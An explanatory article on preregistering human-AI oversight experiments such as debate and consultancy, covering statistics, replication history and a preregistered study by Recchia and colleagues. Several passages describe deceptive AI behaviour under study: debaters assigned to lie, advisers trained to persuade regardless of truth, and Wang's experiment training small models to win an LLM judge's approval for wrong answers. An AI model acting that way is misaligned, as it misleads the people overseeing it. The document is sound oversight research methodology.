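# Preregistration of hypotheses and analyses in human-AI oversight experiments

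## Oversight experiments with human judges

In an oversight experiment, people judge the work of an AI system that they could not reliably check alone. AI companies train their models partly on human ratings, which lose their value once raters can no longer tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Their experiments test whether a method of supervision, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a person, helps that person reach the right answer more often. Some researchers preregister these experiments by filing a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, design and analyses before they see any data.

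### One trial

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. One claim was "Most patients who recover from the novel coronavirus will make antibodies." A judge whose views on the pandemic were in line with mainstream science answered "false", with a confidence of 61 on a scale from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then debated the claim for three rounds, with debater A assigned to defend "true" and debater B "false". B cited a study in which 94% of patients had more antibodies than uninfected people, but emphasized the few whose levels were undetectable. A replied that the 94% supported the claim. The judge asked A how long antibodies last. After the third round, the judge switched to "true", with a confidence of 85. Experts who checked the claims against journal articles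 had labelled this one true.

The trial leaves behind a short record:

| Item | In this trial |
|---|---|
| First answer | False |
| First confidence | 61 out of 100 |
| Transcript | Three rounds of argument, with the judge's questions |
| Time spent | About 11 minutes (the average for a session in the study) |
| Final answer | True |
| Final confidence | 85 out of 100 |
| Written reason | Debater A was convincing, and it makes sense that recovering patients make antibodies |

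Researchers can add to this record the correct label, the method of supervision, and the judge's earlier answers to a survey about politics and COVID-19. They could score even this small record in more than one way. They might count only whether the final answer was right, or measure how far the judge's confidence moved towards the truth.

Another session in the same study had the opposite result. Before the debate, a judge with sceptical views on COVID-19 correctly rejected the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, with a confidence of 53. After the debate, the judge accepted the claim with a confidence of 78 and wrote that the debater defending it had won "hands down". A single session can therefore illustrate either success or failure. To learn whether debate helps, researchers have to compare judges' accuracy over many trials with their accuracy under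 some other arrangement.

### Debate and sandwiching as research proposals

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the argument ends, without surveying every destination. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

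Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. If the judge is an algorithm limited to fast computations, it can handle the class of problems known as NP when a single agent gives it answers to check. When two agents debate perfectly in front of it, it can handle PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe to be much larger. People are not algorithms of this kind, and the researchers treated whether debate would work with human judges as a question for experiments. They worried, among other things, that no rebuttal would sway a judge who already believed a false statement.

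Experiments usually depart from the original debate proposal in two ways. First, the proposal lets both agents give the same answer, so neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues preferred to make one debater honest and the other a liar, because human debaters might otherwise both be inclined to tell the truth. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy. Second, experimenters mostly prompt existing models or recruit people to argue, rather than training debaters on the judges' verdicts, so a good result is only indirect evidence about debate as a training method.

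Experimenters also need judges who know less than the debaters. In 2018, when most AI systems were weaker than people, Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information the judge cannot see. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted.

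Sandwiching is a way to test supervision methods such as debate. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. Cotra's running example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early large language model that had trained on a vast amount of writing about illness but tended to answer questions by imitating a random internet user. The aim would be for people without medical training to get advice from it that a doctor would approve.

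Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the suggestion into a procedure. The non-experts may use the model in any way they like, but they may take nothing from the experts, not even material the experts wrote earlier. The experts only grade the result at the end. For their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, loosened the procedure. Participants could only chat with a fixed model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. An answer key makes a study far cheaper, but it doesn't show how well experts could have done with the same model, so the expert benchmark is missing or has to be estimated. The debate studies with human judges described here also rely on answer keys.

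### The conditions that debate has to beat

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little alone, since the questions may have been easy. The simplest comparison is with an unaided baseline, in which the judge sees only the question and the two options. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) calls this the naive judge, and uses the accuracy of people who could read the whole text as an upper limit. Rahman and colleagues instead asked every judge for an answer before the AI help began, as in the trial above, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) uses the same design. Each judge is then their own baseline, so the experiment needs fewer participants, although people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

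Consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, is the method usually compared with debate. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time. The judge can question the adviser but hears from no opponent. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's length limit so that judges would have as much to read per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to persuade people whether or not it is right.

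The even split also has a practical purpose. If an adviser were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by agreeing with everything it said, without supervising it at all. One of the researchers who had used consultancy gave this reason in a reply beneath Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024). With an even split, a judge who always agrees scores only 50%, the same as guessing, and any higher accuracy has to come from something the judge learned or already knew.

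Roger's post argues that researchers should check that debate improves on open consultancy, a simpler method that is a harder baseline to beat. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, and in Roger's definition, training also rewards it for convincing the judge. Roger reasoned that even an adviser with bad intentions will pick the true side whenever the truth is easier to argue. A commenter who works on scalable oversight disputed that truth has this advantage. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational, and a non-expert who reads only that argument may well accept it. Whether truth has an advantage when nobody argues back probably varies with the task.

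Later studies have used the term "open consultancy" more loosely. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and left out the training. They counted a session as open consultancy if the adviser's assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues used the looser sense with human judges.

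Each comparison supports a different conclusion:

| Comparison | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Debate against the unaided judge | The judge learns something from the debate | Whether a single adviser would have helped as much |
| Debate against consultancy | An opponent helps when the adviser is as likely to be wrong as right | Whether debate also beats a model that usually argues for the right answer |
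| Debate against open consultancy | Debate improves on letting the model pick its side and questioning it | Whether the gain lasts when the model is right more or less often |
| Judge with AI help against the model alone | The person adds something beyond agreeing with the model | Whether the addition comes from the method or from what the person already knew |
| Non-experts with AI help against experts | The method can stand in for expertise on this task | Whether it works where no expert can check |

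Of the three baselines compared with debate, consultancy is the easiest to misread. Kenton and colleagues called it a probably weak baseline because its adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, which few real assistants do. Recchia and colleagues think any method has to do better than simply deferring to the model, since a company that gains nothing from its human judges might as well leave them out.

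### The statistics in one example

Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies between human experts. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Debate may be the better method, or the difference may be due to chance variation in the questions and judges.

A hypothesis test starts by assuming that the two methods are equally good, which is the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Here it was 0.04, so if debate and consultancy were equally good, about four in a hundred studies of this size would still show a gap at least this wide. This does not mean there is a 4% chance that debate is no better than consultancy, because the calculation assumes that the methods are equal.

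Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The published percentages are consistent with 130 right answers in the debates and 71 in the consultancies, and a standard two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.043. With 129 right answers in the debates, the p-value is 0.059. A decision about whether to keep one doubtful judgment could therefore change whether a result like this counts as significant.

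A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. When two methods are equal, one test at the 5% threshold has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Different scores from the same trials are correlated, so the increase is smaller, but a researcher who tries several and reports the best one still has more than a 5% chance of reporting a false positive.

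Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. If debate truly gives 84% accuracy and consultancy 74%, a study with 154 debates and 96 consultancies would find a significant difference only about half the time. For 80% power, it would need roughly 260 of each. Researchers can calculate power before they recruit anyone. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 participants would give them 85% power to detect a small effect in their main comparison. A null result from a study with low power is weak evidence about whether the method works.

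A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy, the interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the data fit both a large advantage and almost none. This calculation treats the judgments as independent. Michael and colleagues made the same assumption but acknowledged that it is not strictly true, since 19 people did all the judging and debating and several questions came from the same story, so they ran further checks.

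### Where the results go

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote three of the papers above, and their companies train models on human judgments. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), with funding from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Such a case needs evidence that judges reach the truth when they watch debates, and experiments with human judges are the most direct source of it.

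A false positive could lead a laboratory to trust a form of supervision that does not work, and a study too small to detect a real benefit could lead it to drop a useful one. Either mistake would be hard to notice afterwards. Researchers running an experiment have the answer key and can count the judges' errors, but a company using the same method on questions nobody can yet answer has to rely on how often earlier judges were right when someone could check.

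## What preregistration and registered reports commit researchers to

A researcher who preregisters a study commits to an analysis before knowing its result. With a registered report, a journal also commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Researchers in medicine and psychology developed these practices after seeing how much of the published evidence depended on what people had chosen to report.

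### Drug trials and the replication crisis

Medicine adopted trial registration because a company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the favourable ones. In 1997, the US Congress called for a public register of trials for serious diseases, but it provided no funding or means of enforcement. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for failing to reveal results which suggested that some antidepressants might be harmful. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors then announced that its journals would publish only registered trials, and the rule took effect in July 2005. It probably did more than the law had, since researchers wanted to be able to publish in leading journals. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial, but a register entry does not always include a plan for analysing the data.

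Psychologists worried more about how researchers handled the data within a published study. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) described an experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04). The participants were real and the statistical test was legitimate, but the researchers had obtained an impossible result by making the kinds of choices that psychologists routinely made and rarely reported.

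Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used the term p-hacking for running many analyses on the same data and reporting those that reach significance. They later recalled that they and many colleagues had readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to get a significant result (Simmons et al., 2018). They had thought this was wrong in the way jaywalking is wrong, until their simulations persuaded them it was more like robbing a bank.

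For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were half as large on average. Psychologists came to call this the replication crisis.

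More recently, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found similar results in attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% replicated, meaning the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Small samples can't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Some decline was inevitable, though, because the study only tried to replicate positive results, which tend to include lucky overestimates.

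### How many chances a researcher has

The risk of at least one false positive rises quickly with the number of tests. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5% threshold, the chance of no false positives is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of tests. The risk is therefore 14% with three tests and 40% with ten.

An oversight experiment offers many more than ten. Suppose a team has compared debate with consultancy and collected the records of a few hundred trials. It could measure success in four ways:

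- whether the judge's final answer was right
- how much confidence the judge placed in the right answer
- how far that confidence moved during the session
- a score that penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones

The team could keep every judge, drop those who failed an attention check, or also drop those who finished suspiciously fast. It could then count every judgment separately, average them by judge, or average them by question. Four measures, three exclusion rules and three ways of aggregating make 36 defensible analyses. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%.

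The tests are not independent, because they all use the same trials. For example, one analysis might include every judge and another might leave out the few fastest. A chance result in favour of debate in the first will usually appear in the second too. Each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. If half of the false positives coincide, the chance of getting at least one is 5% + 5% − 2.5% = 7.5%, compared with 9.75% for two independent tests. If all 36 analyses always agreed, the risk would stay at 5%.

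The strength of the correlation therefore matters a great deal. The figures below assume the same correlation between every pair of the 36 tests. This is a simplification, since changing the exclusion rule usually alters a result less than changing the measure.

| Correlation between any two tests | Chance of at least one false positive in 36 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 84% |
| 0.5 | About 55% |
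| 0.8 | About 27% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, a team that tries all 36 analyses and reports the best one has an error rate more than five times the apparent rate.

In a 2011 paper, Simmons and colleagues estimated false-positive rates by simulating 15,000 experiments with no real effect. When a researcher could test two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5, as well as their average, the false-positive rate was 9.5%, compared with 14% for three independent tests. The rate was 7.7% when the researcher could add ten participants to each condition after a nonsignificant first test, 11.7% when they could adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. A researcher who used all four options found a significant effect in 60.7% of the simulations, about the rate expected from 18 independent tests.

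Checking the results repeatedly during recruitment also raises the risk of a false positive. In another simulation, the researcher began with ten participants in each condition, tested again after every additional pair, and stopped as soon as the result was significant or each condition had 50. This produced a false positive 22% of the time.

The problem can arise even if a researcher runs only one of the 36 analyses. A researcher may look at the data, notice that a few judges answered in seconds, sensibly decide to exclude them, and run a single test. With different data, the same researcher might have noticed something else and made a different sensible choice. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) explain in *Preregistering NLP research* that researchers in this situation make their decisions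 implicitly, guided by common sense and the data in front of them.

Researchers now have a fairly good idea of how much results vary with such choices. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports on a project in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published papers, answering the original question but making their own decisions about method. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same estimate as the paper within a narrow margin. The analyst reached the same conclusion as the paper in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. These analysts had no particular reason to prefer one result, so the spread comes largely from honest disagreement.

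AI systems make it easier to search through analyses. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) observe in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* that a person can p-hack a handful of specifications, whereas a language-model agent can work through thousands.

A team can bring the error rate back to 5% in two ways. It can divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that with 36 tests only p-values below about 0.0014 count as significant. This works whatever the correlation between the tests, but it makes real effects much harder to detect. Or the team can choose one of the 36 analyses before seeing the data and base its conclusion on that one. It can still run the other 35, but it can no longer present the most favorable of them as the planned test. Readers then need a way to know that the team made its choice before seeing the data.

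### What a preregistration contains

Researchers usually file a preregistration with a website that has no part in the study and that supplies the time stamp. The Open Science Framework, often shortened to OSF, is run by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit organization. AsPredicted is a simpler service that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn launched in December 2015. It asks eight questions:

1. Have you already collected any data for this study?
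2. What is the main question or hypothesis?
3. What are the key outcome measures, and how will you measure them?
4. How many conditions are there, and what are they?
5. Exactly which analyses will you run to test the main hypothesis?
6. How will you define and handle outliers, and what are your exact rules for excluding observations?
7. How many observations will you collect, or what will determine the number?
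8. Is there anything else you want to preregister?

The website turns the answers into a dated one-page document with a link that anyone can use to check its authenticity. Researchers can keep the document private until they choose to release it, so competitors can't take the idea. They can also give peer reviewers an anonymous copy.

In the example with 36 analyses, specific enough answers to the third, fifth and sixth questions would leave only one analysis. If the team wrote that it would compare how often judges were right, but not which data it would exclude or how it would combine judgments, nine would remain. Nine independent tests would carry a 37% risk of a false positive. A genuine preregistration can therefore be so vague that it leaves researchers much of their freedom to choose an analysis.

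The analyses in the plan are confirmatory, meaning the researchers fixed them in advance to test a stated hypothesis. They may run any others as long as they label them exploratory. An exploratory result can suggest a hypothesis, but an independent test of it requires different data. Researchers also don't have to predict an outcome. Simmons and colleagues focus on the plan for methods and analysis, and consider it perfectly acceptable to pose a question and describe exactly how they will answer it.

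Studies rarely go exactly as expected, so researchers may change the plan if they report the change and explain the reason. Readers can then judge whether the results could have prompted the change.

The time stamp is good evidence that a text existed on a given day and hasn't been altered since. It is weaker evidence of what the researchers knew that day. Researchers using AsPredicted must say whether data collection has begun, but the system depends on their honesty. van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that a dishonest researcher could run a study and "preregister" it afterwards, or file several conflicting plans and later reveal only the one that fits. A private registration doesn't reveal an abandoned study if the researchers never release it. The time stamp is also no evidence that the design is good, because nobody has to review the plan.

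Preregistration makes researchers immune to suspicions of p-hacking when the plan describes the analysis in full and readers have good reason to believe that the data came later. Simmons and colleagues wrote in 2018 that preregistration provides this immunity, which is too strong a claim for preregistration in general.

### How a registered report works

In a registered report, the plan goes through peer review before the researchers collect the data. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 200 journals offered it by 2019. The process usually runs as follows:

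1. The researchers submit the introduction, the methods and the full analysis plan. They may include pilot data, but not results from the main study.
2. Reviewers assess whether the question is worth asking and whether the design could answer it. They can ask for a larger sample, a better comparison or a clearer exclusion rule, and the plan may go back and forth several times. This is Stage 1.
3. The journal rejects the plan or grants acceptance in principle. Acceptance in principle is a commitment to publish the article whatever the results show, on condition that the researchers carry out the study as agreed.
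4. The researchers collect the data and run the analyses in the plan. They can add exploratory analyses, which they label as such.
5. Reviewers read the finished article. At this point, Stage 2, they check that the researchers followed the plan, that the experiment passed its quality checks and that the conclusions follow from the data. They cannot recommend rejection because the hypothesis failed.

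In ordinary publishing, a team that finds no benefit from debate may struggle to interest a journal or may not bother to write the study up, so others see only the successes. Acceptance in principle makes a null result as publishable as a positive one, which removes much of the temptation to search for significance. Preregistration alone leaves that temptation in place and only makes it easier to detect when researchers give in to it.

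Review before data collection can also catch mistakes in the design of an expensive study. For example, a Stage 1 reviewer who notices that the consultancy condition is unfair can have it changed before the experiment is run. However, recruitment has to wait until the reviewers are satisfied, which delays the study. Registered reports are also less available in computing than in psychology. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no natural language processing journal that offered them.

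### What does not count as preregistration

Several other kinds of document resemble a preregistration. Some are useful, but they do not commit researchers in the same way.

Preregistrations often include a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs. On its own, a power analysis only discourages researchers from stopping recruitment early or extending it. A team can calculate that it needs 200 judges, recruit exactly 200 and still choose among 36 analyses at the end.

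An internal plan, such as a shared document or a funding proposal, may be as detailed as any preregistration, and it helps honest researchers remember what they intended. But people outside the team usually can't check when the researchers wrote it or whether they edited it after the results came in.

Some researchers write that their analysis was "pre-specified". Zhu and colleagues apply the word to the design of an experiment on AI-assisted research and to the rubric that three experts used to score the output. Of the 100 runs in which AI agents worked without human checkpoints, 72% had a critical failure, compared with 16% of the 100 runs with checkpoints and more rigid computation. With a gap that wide, the result depends far more on the definition of a critical failure than on the choice of statistical test. A reader can't tell from the word "pre-specified" alone when a team settled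 such a definition or where to find the original.

A more elaborate safeguard is to lock the specification file with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. If a team publishes the hash of its plan before an experiment and the plan itself afterwards, anyone can check that the plan matches the hash. The plan can stay secret until then because the hash doesn't reveal its contents.

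Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used this method in a study with no human judges. Wang trained small language models on mathematical word problems, rewarding them when an LLM judge accepted their answers, to find out how quickly and thoroughly they would learn to win approval for wrong answers. For each of the study's seven stages, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a specification from Wang's design, Wang reviewed it, and they recorded its hash before that stage's runs began. Any later changes went into dated addenda.

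A hash doesn't show when a specification was written, since someone could write the specification after the experiment and hash it the same way. Wang describes hashes and addenda but no deposit with an outside registry, so readers have to rely on Wang's account of the order of events. If a team sends the hash to a registry or posts it somewhere public and dated before the first run, the locked file works as a preregistration.

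Wang's appendix is nonetheless more informative than many formal registrations, because it lists the deviations stage by stage. The first-stage scoring rule recognized an answer only if a particular marker came before it. Some models stopped using the marker, so the rule counted correct answers as wrong, and Wang replaced it and rescored the earlier runs. Wang also chose one of the main outcome measures after seeing second-stage results. Although Wang locked each new specification, he had already learned from the earlier data, so the later stages were only partly independent of it.

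The strictest part of the study was a blind test. Wang had found a statistic that seemed to predict how badly an LLM judge would be fooled, locked the prediction formula, and then tested it on three LLM judges not used to choose it. The new statistic's average error in predicting the extent of the deception was about twice that of a simpler one. The specification didn't include a criterion for passing, so Wang used one from the previous stage, and the statistic failed. Choosing a criterion that late would have been much more worrying if the statistic had passed.

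The differences between these documents come down to three questions:

| Document | Can outsiders check the date? | Does it fix the analysis? | Do reviewers see it before the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power analysis | Only if the team registers it | No, only the sample size | No |
| Internal plan | Usually not | If it is specific | No |
| "Pre-specified" in an article | Only if the article links to a dated plan | If the plan is specific | No |
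| Hash-locked specification | Only if the team publishes or deposits the hash beforehand | If it is specific | No |
| Preregistration | Yes | If it is specific | No |
| Registered report | Yes | Yes, and reviewers check that it is specific | Yes |

### The effects in other fields

Registered reports have supported their hypotheses much less often than ordinary articles. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

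The figure for ordinary articles is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists found. Even if all their hypotheses had been true, 96% of the tests would have succeeded only if the studies had 96% power on average, far more than most psychologists aim for. Selective publication, p-hacking or both must have removed many of the failures. The 44% for registered reports is harder to interpret, because nobody randomly assigned researchers to a format. Some may have chosen a registered report because they doubted the hypothesis or feared that a journal would reject a null result. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible explanation for the gap, but the comparison can't show how much of it these factors explain.

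There is less evidence that ordinary preregistration has the same effect. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 unregistered studies on related topics. They did not find a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors among the preregistered studies, though these had larger samples and more often included power calculations. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results with preregistration (64% versus 79%, and 48% versus 66%), but they counted registered reports as preregistered studies, which may explain much of the difference.

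Vague plans are one possible reason. In economics journals, researchers found less p-hacking and publication bias among preregistered studies only when the authors had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

Another possible reason is that researchers depart from their plans. Departures are common, and many are harmless. The team that matched the 193 pairs had itself preregistered a sample of 210 studies, but it lost some because their journals were missing from the database it used to find matches. The team reported the shortfall and the reasons for it, so readers can see that the results did not cause it.

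A more serious case involved prominent advocates of preregistration. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues, including the executive director of the Center for Open Science, published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable" in *Nature Human Behaviour*. UC Santa Barbara announced at the time that four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, using preregistration, large samples and careful replication. The researchers credited these practices for the 86% replication rate.

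Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer disputed this. In a draft quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they objected that the study could not support a causal claim because all four laboratories had used the same practices, leaving no group without them for comparison. In the published critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they added that the original researchers had planned to study an outcome other than replicability and had not preregistered the replicability analyses, despite stating in their paper that they had.

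The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in 2024. Its reasons included the missing preregistration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", which preregistration is meant to prevent. The laboratories had filed plans for parts of the project, but they did not cover the claim in the title.

Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, describes in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* how much work it took to establish this. The paper stated that the pilot studies had been preregistered too, but a search of the project's files found only a handful of registrations. Two peer reviewers had complained before publication that the paper contained too little about the pilots, but the journal accepted it anyway.

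## A preregistered oversight study and how its plan held up

Recchia and colleagues preregistered both experiments in *Confirmation bias*, with a separate plan for each on the Open Science Framework. They also published a list of their deviations from those plans, which is unusual. In psychology, most deviations go unreported or are reported only unsystematically, according to *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting them.

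Recchia and colleagues presented the shorter of the paper's two versions at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Singapore in January 2026. The extended version lists the deviations and fully describes the first experiment, which they call preliminary and summarize in two paragraphs in the conference version.

### The first experiment

The team recruited 192 judges in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge answered four questions with two options each: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on surgery and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know. The adviser was GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each judge's questions correctly and one wrongly. The team warned judges in the instructions that the adviser was usually but not always right.

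Judges first gave a probability for each answer, then questioned the model in a chat window and gave their probabilities again. They were not allowed to look anything up, and they typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

The study varied two things independently in a 2×2 design. Half of the judges could read two arguments by GPT-3.5 before the chat, one for each answer, which amounts to a single-round debate. Separately, half knew that they could earn a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy. To measure the strategy, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 each judge's conversations, told it to imitate the judge, and tested it on 72 similar questions. A judge earned the bonus if the model's accuracy rose by ten percentage points. No judge earned it, although one judge's transcripts raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on judges' answers.

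The plan excluded judges who averaged less than two minutes per question or who missed more than three comprehension questions in the instructions. The team replaced them until it had 192 judges. These rules are precise, but they could remove slightly different kinds of people from the two groups, because judges who saw the arguments had more to read and one extra comprehension question.

Several of the eight hypotheses concern log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 1.1 and 99% becomes 4.6. Certainty would have infinite log-odds, so the team clamped probabilities to between 1% and 99%. The percentages for hypotheses 1, 2 and 4 below are estimates from the team's simpler regression models.

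| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judges put more probability on the right answer after the chat | 52% before, 75% after | Yes |
| 2. Judges are right more often after the chat | 56% before, 69% after | Yes |
| 3. Assisted judges are right more often than the model alone | 71% against 75% (p = 0.007) | No, the reverse |
| 4. Judges move towards the model's answer | 53% before, 81% after | Yes |
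| 5. They move less when the model is wrong | Log-odds rose by 0.80 when it was wrong and 1.51 when it was right (p = 0.02) | Yes |
| 6. Reading both arguments increases the gain in hypothesis 1 | p = 0.38 | No |
| 7. Reading both arguments increases the gain in hypothesis 2 | p = 0.43 | No |
| 8. Reading both arguments widens the gap in hypothesis 5 | p = 0.48 | No |

The four supported hypotheses are weak evidence about supervision. Judges began at 55%, barely above chance, and then talked to a model that was right three times in four, so they would have improved just by copying it. The third hypothesis tests whether the judges improved on the model's answers, and they made them worse. They gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model was wrong, but to finish at 71% overall, they must have gone wrong on about 100 occasions when the model was right.

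The count of 72 successes also overstates how sceptical judges had to be. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer in the chat, although it had given the wrong one when the team prepared the questions. In another 40, judges caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In four of the remaining 12, the judge seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

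Because the plan lists eight hypotheses, readers can correct for multiple comparisons across all of them, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.006. Hypotheses 1, 2 and 4 still pass, with p-values below 0.001. The p-value for the judges' shortfall against the model is just above the threshold, and the p-value for the fifth hypothesis is well above it.

The last three hypotheses compare two methods of supervision, and the experiment was too small to test them reliably. The team had calculated its sample size for the comparison between judges and the model, to which all 192 judges contribute. A comparison between two groups of 96 has only a 28% chance of detecting an effect of the same standardized size. Judges who could read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain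 of ten, so they support only the conclusion that the experiment didn't detect an overall benefit.

A planned subgroup analysis compared each group of judges separately with the model's 75%. Judges without the arguments were significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003), while judges with them were not (p = 0.37). This doesn't show that the arguments made the difference, because two groups can fall on either side of a significance threshold without differing significantly from each other. The direct comparison between the groups, in the seventh hypothesis, found no significant difference. The conference version includes the two separate comparisons but not the direct one, although Recchia and colleagues do describe the outcome there as a failure to find benefits.

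### The gain on the model's wrong answers

The team also ran an analysis that was not in the plan, covering only the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Judges with access to both arguments were right more often on these questions (p < 0.001). This may be the most interesting result of the experiment, because a supervisor's job is to catch wrong answers.

There are reasons to take it seriously. Each judge saw exactly one such question, so the analysis doesn't count the same judge several times. A p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after a correction for 50 tests. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with LLM judges.

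But the plan's eighth hypothesis already covered nearly the same idea. It predicted that judges who read both arguments would be better at following the model when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong. The planned test used changes in log-odds, and its result was null. The positive result appeared when the researchers counted right answers instead. Both measures are reasonable, and a team without a plan could have reported only the second.

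The arguments seem to have made judges less deferential in general. On average, their log-odds moved towards the model's answer by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for judges who had not seen the arguments. A judge who trusts the model less will catch more of its mistakes but will also be less sure when it is right. This drawback showed up in a planned analysis of calibration using the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Judges with the arguments scored 0.376 and those without scored 0.329 (p = 0.006). The experiment therefore produced one significant result in favour of showing both arguments and one against.

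A real supervisor also doesn't know which answers are wrong, so can't use the method only on those. If the whole four-point gap between the groups came from questions the model got wrong, judges' accuracy on those questions rose by about 16 points. The same improvement would raise overall accuracy by eight points with a model that was wrong half the time, and by less than one point with a model that was wrong 5% of the time. The finding is a good hypothesis for a new experiment that uses accuracy on the model's mistakes as the primary outcome and includes many more mistakes.

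### The second experiment

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues cut the number of hypotheses from eight to three, partly to reduce the risk of false positives. They recruited 106 judges in the United Kingdom through the freelance marketplace Upwork, choosing people who had already completed a small version of the task reliably. Each judge answered 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. The adviser was now GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the questions.

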